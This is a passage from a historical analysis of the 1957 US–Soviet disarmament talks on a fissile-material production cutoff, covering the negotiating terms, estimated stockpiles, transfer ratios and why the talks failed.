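The two documents also treated Britain differently. In the approved paper, British material would be added to the American and Soviet contributions, and a further provision would spare Britain some of the transfers by letting them apply only to material above a certain minimum. In the memorandum, the British contribution counted towards the total. If Britain gave 20 kg of a 200 kg transfer, the other two would split the remaining 180 kg 53 to 47, with the United States giving about 95 kg and the Soviet Union about 85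 kg.

Stassen added that 200 kg was not a suggestion about the total. By the figures inspectors use today, that amount would make seven or eight simple bombs if it was highly enriched uranium and about 25 if it was plutonium. The approved paper gave no total either. It limited the transfers to a small scale and repeated Stassen's 1956 assurance that each power would stay heavily armed. The effect of any ratio on the balance between the two countries would depend on how much each held, which neither would have to reveal.

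The drafts allowed the material to be stored under inspection in either national or international stockpiles, so it would not have to leave the country. Dulles made the plan sound more ambitious at a press conference on 25 June, when he spoke of sending material from war stockpiles to an international atoms-for-peace pool (reported in a New Zealand newspaper article, *U.S. Policy on Arms Cuts*, on the Papers Past site). Under the terms his officials had drafted, the United States could have moved it to a guarded store at home, where it would still be within reach if the agreement later broke down.

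The June position paper went back to 55 to 45, again with equal shares as the fallback. Stassen's 53 to 47 did not survive.

### The Western paper of 29 August

The four Western members of the Subcommittee presented their joint terms on 29 August, as part of a package that also covered troops, military budgets, outer space and surprise attack. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, later circulated the full text to its members as an annex to his *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1957). Section IV of the proposals dealt with fissile material and section V with nuclear tests.

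The cutoff no longer had even an estimated date. After the convention came into force, the five Subcommittee governments would appoint technical experts to design an inspection system, and the experts would submit a progress report within ten months. The governments would then have to approve the design and install the system. Once the Board of Control certified that an effective system was in place, all parties would have one month before their new production had to go to peaceful uses.

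The word "certified" gave each government a good deal of power to delay the cutoff. Important decisions of the board needed the votes of all five Subcommittee members, and certifying the inspection system would almost certainly have counted as important. The Soviet Union could have delayed the cutoff by refusing to accept the system, and so could the United States, France or Britain, each of which had reasons to want more time. During any delay, all of them could have kept producing material for weapons.

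The clause on transfers was vaguer than in earlier drafts. The producers would "fix the specific ratios" among themselves, but the paper gave no numbers. In June the Americans had wanted transfers to start immediately after the cutoff, but now the dates were still to be agreed. The requirement to contribute had applied to the three nuclear powers by name. It now applied to any party producing material for weapons when production stopped, which would have included France if it had begun by then.

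The text no longer mentioned refabrication or unused material, but the Western governments had not given up the right to rebuild their weapons. The cutoff applied only to "future production", so a government could use material made before the cutoff for any purpose until it transferred that material. On a plain reading, governments could rebuild old bombs, finish half-built ones and build new ones from material in storage. Stassen had warned in April that the Soviets, the British and the French were worried about this, but the final offer did not address their concern.

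The rules for other countries had also become looser. Under the American plan in May, and at first in June, countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to make any, with the promise applying from the start of the treaty. Officials later deleted it from the June paper, and the August text did not restore it. The cutoff would have bound a country such as France like everyone else, but until it took effect, France could have produced fissile material and built a bomb.

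The limits on transferring weapons to other countries were also delayed. The June paper had applied them from the day the agreement took effect, but the August paper applied them only from the cutoff. After the cutoff, a government could transfer a nuclear weapon to another country only under an arrangement that restricted its use to individual or collective self-defence. NATO is a collective defence alliance, so the United States could still have supplied its members with weapons on those terms. Governments could transfer fissile material only for non-weapons purposes.

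Section V used the suspension of tests to put pressure on the negotiations over inspection. All parties would stop testing for 12 months after the convention took effect, if they had agreed on monitoring posts and other controls. They would stop for another 12 months if each government was satisfied with the monitoring and with progress on inspection for the cutoff. If the cutoff inspection was not in place after 24 months and production had not stopped, any party could resume testing. The section did not specify what would happen to testing if the cutoff had begun by then.

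Eisenhower had confused reporters by seeming to offer a test suspension by itself, and in June Dulles explained that the two sides had to agree on the cutoff at the same time as the suspension, although production might not stop until months later. The August timetable allowed ten months for a progress report. That would have left the governments only two months to judge the report before the first suspension ran out, and at most 14 months to install a system that nobody had yet designed.

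Every obligation also depended on inspection continuing to work. A government could suspend its commitments by written notice if another party committed an important violation, or if any state, including one outside the convention, did something that seriously endangered that government's security. It could then produce material for weapons again.

The Western governments asked that, within three months of the start of the convention, the parties provide inventories of military installations, forces and certain armaments in the agreed inspection zones, including the bombers and missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. But the parties would not have to list nuclear weapons or the material in them unless a later annex required it. The table compares the terms that Stassen gave Zorin informally with those that the four governments proposed jointly.

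| | Stassen's memorandum, 31 May | Western paper, 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | New fissile material for weapons, from about 1 April 1959 | New fissile material for weapons, from one month after the board certified inspection |
| Left alone | Existing weapons, which governments could rebuild | Existing weapons and all material on hand, which governments could use to build or rebuild weapons |
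| Given up | All material outside weapons; some material from weapons, split 50–50 or 53–47 after Britain's share; tests for 10 months | Some material from past production, in ratios and amounts to be agreed; tests for 12 months, with a possible 12 more |
| Not declared | Total past production, the number of weapons and the material inside them | Total past production, the number of weapons, the material inside them and the material in storage |

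## What the offer would have done to two unequal stockpiles

If the cutoff had taken effect on 1 April 1959, the date Stassen offered Zorin, the United States would have stopped production with roughly seven times as much weapon-grade uranium as the Soviet Union and about four times as much plutonium. Nobody at the London talks could have given those figures, because they rest on records the American government released decades later and on reconstructions of Soviet output that are still rough.

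### What each country had

The figures for American uranium are the most reliable. The Department of Energy's official production history, *Highly Enriched Uranium*, lists output for every year from 1945. The plants made 3.9 tonnes of uranium-235 in 1952, 41 tonnes in 1956 and 77 tonnes in 1960. Strauss said in September 1956 that the country was making in a month what it had once made in a year, and he was about right.

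Adding up the annual totals would overstate the stock, because operators often ran enriched uranium through the plants again. The Department of Energy counts 194.6 tonnes fed back in this way. A safer measure is uranium enriched to between 90 and 96 per cent, the grade used in weapons, although some of it went to reactors. The United States had made about 190 tonnes of uranium-235 at that grade by 1 April 1959, assuming a quarter of that year's output had been produced by then.

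American plutonium production can be estimated from the reactors' start-up dates and design power. According to the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*, eight reactors at Hanford and five at Savannah River in South Carolina were running by 1959. If they had run continuously at design power, making 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, they would have produced about 15 tonnes by April. Shutdowns would have lowered that figure, and the upgrades of the 1950s would have raised it.

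The Soviet Union never declared its military plutonium production. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, worked out each reactor's output from memoirs and declassified Soviet documents. His yearly figures add up to 3.0 tonnes by the end of 1957 and 4.1 tonnes by April 1959. Not all of this went into weapons, because reprocessing plants lost about 13 per cent of the plutonium to waste in the early 1950s.

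The figure for Soviet uranium is the least certain of the four. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates the total at 1,250 tonnes of 90 per cent enriched uranium, give or take 120. He doesn't break this down by year, but he does give dates and capacities for the enrichment plants. If capacity grew steadily between those dates and all of it went to weapon-grade uranium, the Soviet Union had made about 26 tonnes of uranium-235 by April 1959. That estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter or more in either direction, so the true ratio might be anywhere between five to one and ten to one.

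| | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in weapon-grade uranium, made by 1 April 1959 | 190 tonnes | about 26 tonnes | 7:1 |
| Plutonium, made by 1 April 1959 | about 15 tonnes | about 4 tonnes | 4:1 |
| Uranium-235 in weapon-grade uranium, made during 1959 | 61 tonnes | about 11 tonnes | 6:1 |
| Plutonium, made during 1959 | 2 to 3 tonnes | 1.3 tonnes | 2:1 |

On 1 July 1957, the deadline Stassen had first proposed, the United States would have had about 97 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235 and the Soviet Union perhaps 12. By postponing the date 21 months, the Americans would have let both stocks roughly double.

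The gap in finished weapons was probably a little wider. The American stockpile rose from about 5,500 warheads in 1957 to about 18,600 in 1960, according to declassified government totals. Outside estimates usually put the Soviet stockpile at around 650 and 1,600 in those years.

In February 1960, as Burr reports, Secretary of State Christian Herter told the National Security Council that the United States had a ten-to-one advantage in its stockpile. In July 1961 the Joint Chiefs projected that a freeze in mid-1963 would leave a three-to-one advantage in nuclear material. The two ratios are not directly comparable. Herter's figure fits the warhead counts well but looks high for material, where the rough method above gives about seven to one. For mid-1963 the same method gives about five to one, so the Chiefs may have overestimated the Soviet stock of material. The American lead was shrinking,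 but probably more slowly than the two official figures suggest.

### How transfers would have changed the ratio

A cutoff with no transfers would have left the ratio between the two stockpiles unchanged. The transfers Stassen offered would have increased it, even though the United States was to give slightly more than the Soviet Union.

Suppose the Americans have 100 units of material and the Soviets have 10. Together they transfer 10 units, split 53 to 47 as in Stassen's memorandum. The United States gives 5.3 units and keeps 94.7, while the Soviet Union gives 4.7 and keeps 5.3. The American lead grows from 10:1 to about 18:1. If the transfers continued at the same split, the Soviet stock would run out after about 21 units in total, and the United States would still have nearly 89.

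In general, if the stocks are A and B, and the two countries transfer a total T of which the United States gives a share s, the new ratio is

(A − sT) / (B − (1 − s)T)

The new ratio equals the old one only if s/(1 − s) = A/B, which means that each country gives the same percentage of its stock. The American share would have to be 91 per cent if the stocks stood at 10:1, and 75 per cent at 3:1. The 60 to 40 split that American officials adopted in the 1960s preserves the balance only if the stocks already stand at 3:2.

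The size of the transfers matters as much as the split. Stassen's illustrative 200 kg would have barely changed the 1959 uranium ratio, moving it from 7.31 to 7.33. By 1962, however, Washington was willing to consider transferring up to 50 tonnes of uranium-235. If each country had transferred that much that spring, the United States would have lost about an eighth of its weapon-grade uranium and the Soviet Union about three quarters. An American position paper of March 1962, which Burr quotes, acknowledged that under equal transfers "the Soviet stockpile would be depleted before the U.S. stockpile". Proportional transfers were the fallback if Moscow objected.

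Because nobody had counted the stocks, even a proportional rule meant to preserve the ratio between them could have changed it. Suppose the United States actually has 190 tonnes and the Soviet Union 26, and both accept the Joint Chiefs' ratio of three to one. The United States transfers 30 tonnes and the Soviet Union 10, which leaves them with 160 and 16. The American lead, a little over seven to one before the transfer, is now ten to one.

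A government also has a reason to understate its stock under such a rule, because it then gives up less. Even honest estimates have large margins of error. Podvig's margin for total Soviet uranium production is 120 tonnes, about four times what the Soviet Union had made by April 1959. Diakov's margin for plutonium is 8 tonnes, twice the whole stock at that date. In 1994 the American government announced that it had made 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and it later raised the total by 51 tonnes. The Department of Energy explains that the first figure came from incomplete reports and that nobody had checked it with a material balance.

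The ratio may not have been the right thing to worry about. In the example with 100 and 10 units, the ratio nearly doubles, but the absolute gap falls slightly, from 90 units to 89.4. A country that only needs enough weapons to retaliate might care little about either number as long as its own stock stays above some minimum. But transfers in equal or nearly equal shares would bring the Soviet Union down to that minimum long before the United States. Soviet officials would have had to trust an American estimate, or reveal their own figures, to know how close they were.

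### More weapons from the same metal

The right to refabricate old weapons was valuable because plutonium and uranium decay too slowly to matter militarily. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and uranium-235 lasts far longer. A factory can take apart an old bomb, melt and purify the metal, and cast it into new parts, though some is lost in the process. Diakov assumes, based on American experience, that about 5 per cent of Soviet plutonium was lost in making weapon components. Apart from such losses, old bombs are a reserve of raw material, and the country with more of them has more material for new weapons.

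By the late 1950s, bombs needed much less fissile material than those of 1945. Diakov assumes that devices in Soviet tests used an average of 4 kg of plutonium, compared with 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet plutonium stock in April 1959 was enough for nearly 700 weapons at 6 kg each, or over 1,000 at 4 kg.

American production in 1960 supports the same conclusion. According to a history that Burr cites, the year's fissile material was enough for more than 7,000 weapons, compared with about 140 a year at the start of the decade. The plants made 68 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235 that year, enough for about 2,700 weapons at 25 kg each. Plutonium made that year accounts for some of the difference, but most of it must come from designs that used less uranium.

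Rebuilding the least efficient bombs first would have gained the most. A large bomb meant for a city might have become several small warheads meant for tanks or aircraft.

The United States later had something close to half a cutoff. It stopped making uranium for weapons in 1964, when, according to the Department of Energy, it had met its defence needs, but it kept introducing new types of warhead into the late 1980s. This suggests that a ban on new uranium would not have stopped the design of new warheads, though it isn't a clean test because the country was still making new plutonium for most of that time.

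A cap would still have limited new types of weapon, because recycling can't supply them in large numbers unless the owner gives up other weapons. Some of the weapons the Pentagon wanted, particularly for shooting down aircraft and missiles, needed a lot of material. The Joint Chiefs concluded in 1961 that the shortage would hurt the Soviet Union more. With a smaller stock, Soviet planners would have had to choose sooner between long-range warheads and other weapons.

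### Tritium, the ingredient that decays

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was an exception because it wears out. A small quantity in the core of a bomb fuses when the bomb goes off, releasing a burst of neutrons that splits more of the plutonium or uranium. Designers can therefore get a larger explosion from the same amount of metal, or the same explosion from less.

The amount of tritium in a weapon falls by 5.5 per cent a year and has to be replenished, according to a history of the weapons plants by the Lyncean Group, an American science discussion society. The history cites a 1999 official statement that no weapon in the American arsenal would work as designed without tritium.

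If a cutoff had stopped tritium production as well, each government could have kept some weapons fully charged by taking the gas from others. The number it could keep charged would have shrunk by 5.5 per cent a year:

| Years after production stops | Share of weapons still fully charged |
|---|---|
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 32% |

A freeze would have turned into a slow reduction, at the same percentage rate for both countries, without anyone counting the stockpiles. Spare tritium or weapons redesigned to need less of it would have delayed the reduction. Such a reduction is a surprisingly good answer to the problem of proportional transfers, but American officials worked to keep it out of the agreement.

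The 1957 drafts covered only "fissionable" material, so their wording would have allowed production of tritium, which is not fissionable, to continue. The question came up openly in late 1959, when Charles Coolidge, a lawyer whom Eisenhower had asked to study arms control, told the National Security Council that the nuclear stockpile would degenerate within four or five years of a cutoff and leave the missiles and bombers useless. State Department officials thought he was wrong, and from decay alone, three quarters of the tritium would have remained. But his point about tritium surprised Eisenhower, and Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, wanted someone to remind the president that the proposal did not cover tritium.

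Eisenhower was less worried than his officials. According to Burr, he told the Council in February 1960 that if the United States had to give up tritium, so would the Soviet Union, which would reduce its ability to destroy the United States. The position paper that followed in March excluded tritium anyway. The Joint Chiefs later argued for leaving it out altogether instead of negotiating a quota, because nobody could say in advance how much the country would need and inspecting a quota would be complicated.

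Excluding tritium from the cutoff would have created an inspection problem. Tritium is made in reactors, and several at Savannah River made both tritium and plutonium. Operators make tritium by loading lithium in place of uranium-238, and each neutron yields one atom of either tritium or plutonium. Since a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much, a reactor that could make 1 kg of tritium in a year could instead make roughly 80 kg of plutonium, enough for ten bombs. Under a cutoff that allowed tritium, some military reactors would have stayed open, and inspectors would have had to verify what was inside them.

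### If production had stopped in 1959

Most of the material the two countries eventually put into weapons did not yet exist in April 1959. American plants made another 341 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235 by the end of 1964, and Soviet plants kept producing until 1988. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that the Soviet Union made 130 tonnes of plutonium for weapons in all, and the United States about 90 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium.

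| | Made before 1 April 1959 | Made afterwards | Share made before |
|---|---|---|---|
| American uranium-235 | 190 tonnes | 341 tonnes | 36% |
| Soviet uranium-235 | about 26 tonnes | about 1,100 tonnes | 2% |
| American plutonium | about 15 tonnes | about 75 tonnes | 17% |
| Soviet plutonium | about 4 tonnes | about 126 tonnes | 3% |

A cutoff that held would therefore have prevented the production of almost nine tenths of the uranium and about nine tenths of the plutonium. At 25 kg per bomb, that uranium alone would be enough for about 58,000 bombs.

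That result would have required both governments to sign, refrain from secret production and stay in the agreement for decades, although the American drafts let either of them suspend it. It would also have depended on the plants slowing down, which the drafts did not require. If the diffusion plants had kept running at full power, the 341 tonnes might have been produced anyway and stored in guarded warehouses, although civilian reactors of the time had little use for weapon-grade uranium.

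There is a good case that the freeze was worth having even at seven to one. The Soviet Union would have kept enough uranium for about 1,000 simple bombs, plus its plutonium, far more than it needed to destroy the largest American cities. The United States would have kept several times that. Neither country would have been at the other's mercy for lack of fissile material. The Soviet Union might have been for lack of missiles, but the cutoff did not limit those.

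Both governments also eventually decided that they had made too much fissile material. The United States declared 374 tonnes of highly enriched uranium surplus to its weapons needs in 1994 and 2005, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, and Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes into reactor fuel. Podvig estimates that Russia would still have enough for more than 30,000 warheads after the dilution. A cutoff would have prevented the production of a lot of material, much of which the two countries later spent years getting rid of.

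The inequality is harder to dismiss from the Soviet side. The United States would have given up about two thirds of the weapon-grade uranium it eventually made, and the Soviet Union nearly all. Nobody in Moscow could have known those figures in 1957, but officials there knew which plants they were building. The enrichment plant at Angarsk in Siberia started up in October 1957. The first of three underground reactors near Krasnoyarsk started in August 1958 and could make 378 kg of plutonium a year. Stassen's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to stop using that reactor for weapons after about seven months. The United States had already brought its last big diffusion plant into full operation in February 1956.

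## Why the 1957 talks ended without agreement

In his main statements of 1957, Zorin objected that the Americans wanted to stop making new fissile material while keeping their bombs, and that they would not stop testing unless Moscow agreed to this. This differed from the complaint that the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin made openly in 1964, that a cutoff would preserve the American head start. Both delegations said in 1957 that they wanted a limited first step, but each chose one that the other had strong reasons to refuse.

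### What the Soviet Union wanted to stop first

When the Subcommittee reconvened in London on 18 March, Zorin presented a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons in two stages. The Soviet Government (1957) explained it to China in a memorandum four days later. All countries would first give up the use of nuclear weapons and stop stationing them abroad. In 1959 they would stop producing them, withdraw them from their armed forces and destroy their stockpiles. The United States, the Soviet Union and China would also cut their forces to 2.5 million men each by the end of 1958, and to between 1 and 1.5 million in 1959.

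The plan would have ended production only in the same stage as the destruction of every existing weapon, so it did not allow for a cutoff that left existing weapons in place. Inspectors also could not fully verify the plan, as the Soviet delegation had conceded in 1955.

The Western delegations would discuss only partial measures, so on 30 April Zorin offered a shorter list. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957) includes his later summary of it. Governments would solemnly renounce the use of nuclear weapons, reduce their forces and military budgets, and gradually close their bases on foreign soil. They would deal with nuclear tests separately and at once. The summary mentions no halt to the production of weapons or material. The Soviet Union had apparently dropped the nuclear measure the Americans most wanted when it moved from complete to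 partial disarmament.

Stassen had seen a version of these proposals a few days earlier. In a telegram about his meeting with Zorin on 27 April, he reported telling Zorin that they seemed serious, but that the United States could not promise to hold back its nuclear weapons if an aggressor attacked its vital interests. In his memorandum of 31 May, Stassen offered a weaker promise. A country could use nuclear weapons in self-defence against a nuclear attack, or against any attack too large to repel without them, and would judge for itself whether an attack was that large. Zorin answered in August that aggressors had always claimed to be defending themselves, and that such a clause would make nuclear weapons legal.

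On 14 June, two weeks after receiving the memorandum, the Soviet delegation proposed suspending tests for two or three years, with control posts in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and the Pacific. This was a real concession because it would have put foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and Stassen welcomed it. But the suspension was to be independent of every other measure, and the proposal did not limit the production of fissile material. The United States and the Soviet Union would have stopped improving their weapon designs while their plants kept running. That would have suited the Soviet government, which had less fissile material and was still building plants, although no Soviet statement gave this as the reason.

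### Zorin's answer to the cutoff

At an August meeting, Stassen, speaking for the United States, asked how the Soviet Union meant to carry out the halt to weapons manufacture in its March plan, and whether it would let experts study the inspection this would require (United Nations, 1957).

On 27 August, Zorin read out a long statement from his government in reply. The Western governments presented their joint paper two days later, but they had already explained its main terms. Dulles had recently said that the United States could not safely give up making weapons from its existing material. Zorin asked what the point of a cutoff was if the Americans would go on manufacturing bombs "just as before". He said a cutoff would reduce the danger of nuclear war only when "indissolubly linked" to a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of the stockpiles.

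He was right about the terms, but "just as before" was an exaggeration. If Strauss was right that the Americans had no reserve of fissile material outside their weapons, a cutoff would have ended most of the growth in their arsenal.

The two sides were also using similar words for different things. The Soviet plan would have stopped the manufacture of weapons, whereas the American plan would have stopped the manufacture of fissile material for them. A government that closed its diffusion plants but kept its bomb factories open would have satisfied the American plan but not the Soviet one. Stassen nevertheless described the cutoff as the practical way to end weapons manufacture, and Zorin could easily show that this was not literally true.

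Zorin's other objection was that the Americans presented the cutoff as a way to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons while preparing to supply them to their NATO partners, including West Germany. He had raised the matter privately with Stassen on 16 April. According to another telegram from Stassen, Zorin said that the United States had bases along the Soviet border, while the Soviet Union had none near the United States, and that the presence of foreign units with nuclear weapons had become urgent only recently. Stassen answered that American law prohibited giving nuclear weapons to other countries but allowed American forces to keep them abroad with the host country's consent.

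A cutoff would have left existing nuclear weapons where they were, including some just across the frontier from Soviet troops. The Western paper would also have let the United States supply its allies with bombs for collective self-defence. In its statement of 27 August, the Soviet government said far more about bases, NATO and Germany than about quantities of plutonium or uranium.

### The memorandum and the allies

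By the time the Western governments presented that paper, they had spent much of the summer repairing the damage from Stassen's memorandum. In his telegram of 2 June, Stassen maintained that the British, French and Canadians had been "thoroughly consulted" on the outlines of the new American position, as had the NATO council. He said the Western members of the Subcommittee had agreed he should begin talking informally to the Russians, but acknowledged that detailed negotiations with other governments on the new proposals had not begun. Zorin therefore had dates, percentages and draft commitments before the allies had agreed to them, including several commitments about the allies themselves.

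Britain had started testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific on 15 May. The memorandum proposed a cutoff in April 1959, before Britain could build up much of a stock, and set out for the Russians how British material would count in the transfers. Macmillan, now prime minister, protested to Eisenhower on 3 June. His government wanted enough material for its own arsenal before production stopped, so it had already asked for a compromise on the date.

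The memorandum promised even more on behalf of France, since every signatory that had not yet produced nuclear weapons would renounce making or acquiring them from the day the treaty took effect. France had been making plutonium at Marcoule since 1956. French governments were willing to consider renouncing the bomb if the three nuclear powers stopped making more weapons, but under Stassen's terms France would have had to do so first. The Western governments had dropped the promise by August, although it had been central to Stassen's case for the cutoff.

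Adenauer, the West German chancellor, feared that an agreement based on the existing border would make the division of Germany permanent. Stassen had told Zorin that the United States would help set up an inspection zone in Europe if the countries in it agreed, and the Soviet version of such a zone covered both parts of Germany. Adenauer also faced an election in September. On 29 July the United States, Britain, France and West Germany issued a joint statement linking disarmament to German reunification. The following week Dulles wrote Adenauer a personal letter for the American ambassador to read to him, according to a list of documents in the U.S. Department of State's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*.

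Zorin said the West had given Adenauer a veto over disarmament. This was not true of the first stage. The British delegate David Ormsby-Gore told Zorin in August that the initial cut to 2.5 million men carried no political conditions. But the later cuts, to 2.1 and 1.7 million, did depend on progress with political disputes, the largest of which was Germany. Zorin could fairly complain that the Americans had offered him the lower figures as a concession without committing themselves to reach them.

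Washington called Stassen home in June, and Dulles sent Julius Holmes, a career diplomat, to London as Stassen's deputy. The affair delayed the talks by several weeks, and Stassen lost much of his authority. It probably did not prevent an agreement on the cutoff, because there was no sign that Zorin would have accepted one. His first major proposal after receiving the memorandum, the Soviet offer of 14 June, left out fissile production.

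### An inseparable package

The Western governments presented their paper of 29 August "on the understanding that its provisions are inseparable", according to a copy released by the CIA. Under these terms, the Soviet Union could not accept the suspension of tests and leave the cutoff for later. Stassen had already tied those two measures together in his memorandum, but the August paper also tied them to troop levels, inspection against surprise attack and all its other provisions.

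There was a reasonable argument for tying a test halt to the other provisions. The Soviet Union wanted a halt more than anything else, and the United States would have little left to bargain with once it had granted one. Moch also argued that ending tests alone would not slow the arms race, since countries could keep building weapons of existing designs. But tying the provisions together meant that any government that rejected one important provision had to reject them all.

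At their last meeting, on 6 September, the delegates disagreed about how much this mattered. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (1957), Stassen said they had the outlines of an agreement on a two-year test suspension, with inspection posts, and on a first reduction of conventional armaments. In his view, the one great obstacle was the Soviet refusal to stop producing fissile material for weapons, and everything else was within a "manageable range". If he was right, the inseparability clause stopped the five governments from agreeing on a test suspension.

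Moch was less hopeful. He listed differences over the use of nuclear weapons, troop levels, military budgets, foreign bases and inspection, as well as the cutoff. Zorin pointed out that his Western colleagues did not agree about how close they were to success. He denied opposing a halt to production, but said the West had isolated one part of the problem. He said the Soviet Union favoured a halt together with a ban on nuclear weapons and their removal from national arsenals, which the General Assembly had unanimously set as its aim in 1954.

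The Soviet Union also had an inseparable package, and part of it was something nobody could verify. Moch told Zorin that the Soviet government knew this. Stassen tried to make the first move as small as possible. He said the Soviet Union had only to send technicians to help design an inspection system, could reject the result, and need not stop production until two years after the agreement took effect. He added that Soviet leaders had often said they already had enough nuclear weapons for their defence, so they could safely stop production. Zorin did not take up the offer.

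The Western delegates wanted to meet again in New York on 1 October. Zorin refused to set a date until the General Assembly, where countries outside NATO could speak, had debated disarmament. The five delegations could not agree on a sentence expressing hope for further meetings, so they deleted the last paragraph of their report.

On 20 September the Soviet delegation to the UN General Assembly submitted a further statement of its position. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, again asked for a suspension of tests and proposed that governments give up using nuclear weapons for five years. The Assembly preferred the Western terms, and on 14 November it adopted resolution 1148 by 56 votes to 9, with 15 abstentions. The resolution called for a cutoff under international control and later transfers from existing stocks. Moch had warned in September that such a vote would be worthless without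 Soviet support. He cited the Baruch Plan, the American scheme for international control of atomic energy, which had won a similar majority in 1948 and then come to nothing. The Soviet Union had already announced that it would boycott the Disarmament Commission and its five-member Subcommittee, where the other four members all belonged to NATO. The Assembly enlarged the Commission, but the boycott continued and the Subcommittee never met again.

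### Were the offers serious?

The best contemporary judgment of Soviet intentions came from Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, whose views Lay passed on to the National Security Council in a paper late that year. On 3 September Thompson had cabled that the Soviets considered the Western terms "so heavily weighted in the West's favor" that Washington should not realistically expect them to accept. He also thought Washington should not treat their refusal as a fair test of whether they wanted an agreement. On 23 November he still believed that they "genuinely seek a first step agreement".

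The memorandum to China gives his view some support. It privately described to an ally much the same plan that Zorin was presenting in London, with the same dates, and did not call it a manoeuvre. But a government can mislead its allies too, and the West was sure to refuse the plan. The June offer of test-ban posts is stronger evidence, because the Americans might have accepted it and the Soviet Union would then have had to admit the inspectors.

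Western officials tended to assume the worst about Soviet intentions. In December 1956 NATO's secretary general sent member governments *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November* (Ismay, 1956), an analysis of the latest Soviet proposals that included a section on their propaganda angles. In August 1957 Zorin in turn accused the West of using the talks to camouflage its military preparations. The U.S. Department of State records that Thompson had become more pessimistic by January 1958, when he took a new Soviet announcement of troop cuts as a sign that Moscow did not expect serious talks in the near future.

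Historians disagree mainly about the American side. Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl, in *Atoms for Peace and War* (1989), an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, portray Eisenhower as sincerely seeking to limit the arms race while his advisers fought over the terms. David Tal, in *The American Nuclear Disarmament Dilemma* (2008), gives more weight to the government's doubts about disarmament itself and to the public pressure that kept it negotiating. Burr's view that the proposals were largely non-negotiable is closer to Tal's. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), sees American policy as an attempt to stay ahead while denying the bomb to others. The 1957 cutoff proposal fits that description well, except that American officials gave up the pledge by non-nuclear countries when it interfered with the alliance.

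These accounts can be reconciled. Eisenhower could want a halt in the arms race and still approve terms that protected every important American advantage, because those were the terms his advisers and allies would accept. Khrushchev's position is similarly puzzling. *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2006), for which Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used Kremlin records, describes a leader who wanted to spend less on his armed forces. That makes the Soviet interest in troop cuts believable, but it does not explain why he refused to save money by halting plutonium production as well.

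### Inspection, inequality and Washington

The talks ended without agreement partly because the Soviet Government feared inspection. It told China that it would instruct its delegates to oppose turning the talks to "the issue of supervision". Zorin had already objected in April to policing a production halt, and in August he called the American plan for flights over all Soviet territory a way of choosing targets for bombers.

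The Soviet Union did offer some inspection, but not of its most secret places. Besides the test-ban posts, it proposed observers at large ports, railway junctions and main roads, and aerial photography in parts of Europe and the Far East. Stassen calculated that the eastern zone proposed on 30 April would open 77 per cent of the United States, including a major atomic plant, but only 32 per cent of the Soviet Union, most of it thinly developed. When the West suggested starting in the Arctic, Zorin replied that nobody would learn anything by photographing empty wastes. A cutoff required inspectors inside the plants, and the Soviet Union never proposed admitting them that year.

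The West had its own reasons for insisting on inspection. Moch told Zorin that workers in his constituency had asked how anyone could trust the Soviet Union after its troops crushed an uprising in Hungary the previous November. He also complained that in all their meetings the Soviet delegation had produced only a few dozen vague words on what inspection would involve.

Zorin ignored the offer of an expert study, and fear of inspection does not explain why. His government could have sent technicians and objected to every design they produced, losing only time. Either it thought that even a study would commit it to the principle, or it did not want any cutoff that left the American arsenal in place.

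The unequal stocks may explain the Soviet position. The Soviet Union had perhaps a seventh as much weapon-grade uranium as the United States, and its officials must have known they were behind, even if they did not know by how much. The conditions they attached to a production halt, which included destroying all nuclear weapons, would have removed the American lead without their having to mention it. Mentioning it would have been awkward for a government that had boasted of being level or ahead in hydrogen bombs. This explanation is inferred from Soviet interests, however. Soviet statements in 1957 complained that existing weapons would survive a halt, and a government with an equal stockpile could have made the same complaint.

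Growing Soviet confidence may have mattered too. On 26 August, the day before Zorin read his statement, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. If it expected to be able to reach American cities soon, it had less need of an agreement and more use for the warheads its new plants would supply. But it had been rejecting a standalone cutoff for months before the test, so the missile can at most have hardened its position.

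Opposition in Washington did more to shape the offer than to cause its rejection. The first test suspension was short partly because the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. On 24 June, three of their leading scientists, including Edward Teller, told Eisenhower that more tests would let them develop "clean" bombs that produced little fallout. Zorin called these bombs a myth invented to justify more explosions and pointed out that preparing the next round of tests took 12 months anyway. The delay in the cutoff, the right to build weapons from existing material and the American veto on the control board all helped satisfy officials who doubted the whole idea, but each made the offer less attractive to the Soviet Union.

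Stassen came to think the package itself was the problem, and by early 1958 he wanted to offer a test suspension without the cutoff. Dulles told the National Security Council that he might support this if he considered only the military and technical side, but he opposed it on foreign policy grounds. The allies had taken a long time to agree on the August proposals, and he wanted the United States to stand by them for the time being.

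## The cutoff as a separate offer, 1958 to 1969

Stassen lost the argument over the August package in January 1958, but by March the State Department was recommending much of what he had asked for. Dulles had objected partly to the timing. He told the National Security Council on 6 January that the United States should not change its proposals until it was sure Congress would amend the Atomic Energy Act, according to minutes in the nuclear archive of the human-rights group ICAAD. The Act limited the information about nuclear weapons that the United States could share with its allies. Eisenhower thought NATO might break up if Washington agreed with Moscow to stop testing before Congress had amended the Act.

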